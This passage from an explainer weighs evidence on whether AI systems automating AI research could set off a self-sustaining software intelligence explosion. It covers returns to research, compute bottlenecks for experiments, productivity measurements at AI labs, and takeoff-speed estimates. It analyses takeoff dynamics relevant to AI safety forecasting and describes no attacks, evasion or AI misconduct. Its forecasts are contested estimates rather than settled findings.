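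In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Their estimates also fall on both sides of 1, and they consider the data on research effort and its results very imperfect.

Uncertainty about past efficiency gains makes r uncertain too. If research inputs triple every year and efficiency also triples, r is about 1. A gain of only 1.6-fold a year, which Patel and Han found in small experiments, would make it about 0.4. A tenfold gain, one Epoch AI researcher's best guess for all training, would make it about 2.1. All three figures describe language models, yet progress would accelerate if r were 2.1 and would not if it were 0.4.

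### Whether experiments would break the loop

The model treats research as thinking alone, but AI researchers also have to run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

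Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could find ways around this. More efficient software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could choose more informative experiments, check them for bugs and stop failing ones early.

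Experiments that use less compute help only if small experiments are good enough. If researchers have to test an idea at the scale at which they will use it, they can run the same number of tests however efficient the software becomes. Gundlach and colleagues report evidence that much of the transformer's advantage appears only in large training runs, which suggests that small tests could miss the most important ideas. Eth and Davidson also acknowledge that past researchers may have found new easy ideas each time hardware reached a new scale, which would not happen with a fixed stock of chips.

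Economists would describe this as a dispute over how easily researchers can substitute thinking for computing power. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this ease of substitution from changes in the relative prices of the two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes their findings as inconclusive, although both are among its nine authors. The paper suggests that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and computing power each team gets. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

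Retraining could also slow progress, since each new generation of AI can take months to train. Developers could use some of the gain in efficiency to shorten the runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the system. Eth and Davidson therefore expect retraining to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

### How much AI helps with AI research

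AI systems already do a lot of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's staff wrote code and documents themselves until 2023, copied short pieces of code from chatbots over the next two years, and from 2025 had coding agents that could write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same publication's finding that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also cite its comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

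None of this shows that AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI's index of ability rose in nearly a straight line over the two years when AI took on this work, while the research workforce and its chip supply also grew. Much of the extra effort may have compensated for harder problems. Anthropic's automation ratings have a similar limitation, because AI could take over a growing share of tasks without a matching gain in speed if the remaining tasks set the pace.

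Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how much help would be enough. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI could keep going without any growth in human labour or computing power. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- The return to research, which is r. They put it at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year.
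- The ability gained from more efficient training. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index.
- The extra research that each additional point makes possible, which they call almost unknown.

1 × 6.5 × (extra research per point) > 1, so each point has to add at least 15 percent

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to reach the threshold, switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive. As a rough check, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, scores 16 points lower, and had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent a point over 16 points (1.09^16 ≈ 4). To reach the threshold of 15 percent a point, productivity would have had to rise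 more than ninefold.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining, though the threshold depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, all else equal, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent estimate would exceed it. But the fourfold gain behind that estimate is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because it comes from the staff's own impressions and their labour is only one part of research. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Even a twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4 percent a point, below either threshold.

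An average over 16 points could also obscure a recent change in the gain per point. Suppose the first 12 points doubled researchers' productivity and the last four doubled it again. The recent gain would then be about 19 percent a point, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each point has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows how quickly OpenAI has come to rely on those models, but not how much faster its research is going.

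### Gains that could run out

An acceleration could also begin and then stop. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches will clear them quickly and then be of little use until someone builds a taller one. Several researchers have noticed that AI agents likewise find mostly easy improvements. A series of better models might therefore bring repeated bursts of progress rather than a continuous acceleration.

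Some parts of AI development, such as making fuller use of each chip, also have limited room for improvement. Agents may be best at this kind of work because they can check the result by timing it. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to speed up only in tasks that are easy to check than across all abilities. Narrow research could still lead to a broad advance, for example if agents trying to raise a test score discovered a much more efficient way to learn.

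The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time, gives some idea of how much work improvements take. After 82 improvements, training was 33 times as fast as at the start. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports METR's estimate that each 1 percent gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. If every 1 percent gain took that long, the 33-fold improvement would have taken about 5,600 hours, or a little under three years of one person's work.

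METR then gave six AI models a highly optimised version of the program and up to $10,000 each to improve it. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, people would have improved it by about 4 percent for that money. The models have made only small contributions so far. The test is hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but AI would have to make progress under the same conditions to keep a takeoff going.

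In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill discuss shortages of data, chips and experiments that might stop an acceleration in AI progress. They don't find the evidence for any of these shortages overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. When METR surveyed forecasters in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 8 percent.

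### Hard to find, easy to improve

The difficulty of discovering a design and the difficulty of improving it can be very different. Eth and Davidson's model gives the following times for a thousandfold gain, which takes about ten doublings:

| First doubling | r | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 3.3 years |
| 12 months | 0.5 | About 1,000 years |
| 1 day | 2 | 3.3 days |
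| 1 day | 0.5 | 2.8 years |

The calculation doesn't include how many years people spent looking for the design. A takeoff could last days or centuries, whether the design took a century or an afternoon to find. The speed of the first doubling matters as much as r, and it depends on how many AI researchers the existing chips can run.

A difficult discovery can still slow the first doubling if the earlier research counts towards the cumulative total. With r = 1, doubling the software's efficiency takes as much research as everyone has done so far. If that was a million person-years, ten million AI systems working at a human pace would need about five weeks. But if the discovery is a new method that makes most earlier work irrelevant, the total starts again near zero and the first improvements may take very little effort. Byrnes expects a brain-like method to do this, so he thinks a few people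 could carry out most of a takeoff without help from AI.

An easy discovery can also leave almost nothing to improve. Eth and Davidson cite a study in which close to half the families of algorithms had hardly become more efficient over several decades, at least for large problems. Merge sort, which puts a list in order by comparing its items, dates from 1945. For a list of a million items, it never needs more than about 3 percent above the theoretical minimum number of comparisons, so further research could reduce that number very little. But when the items are numbers, programs can sometimes sort them faster without comparing them. A general learning method might also get close to its limit soon after its discovery, and further progress would then depend on someone finding a different method.
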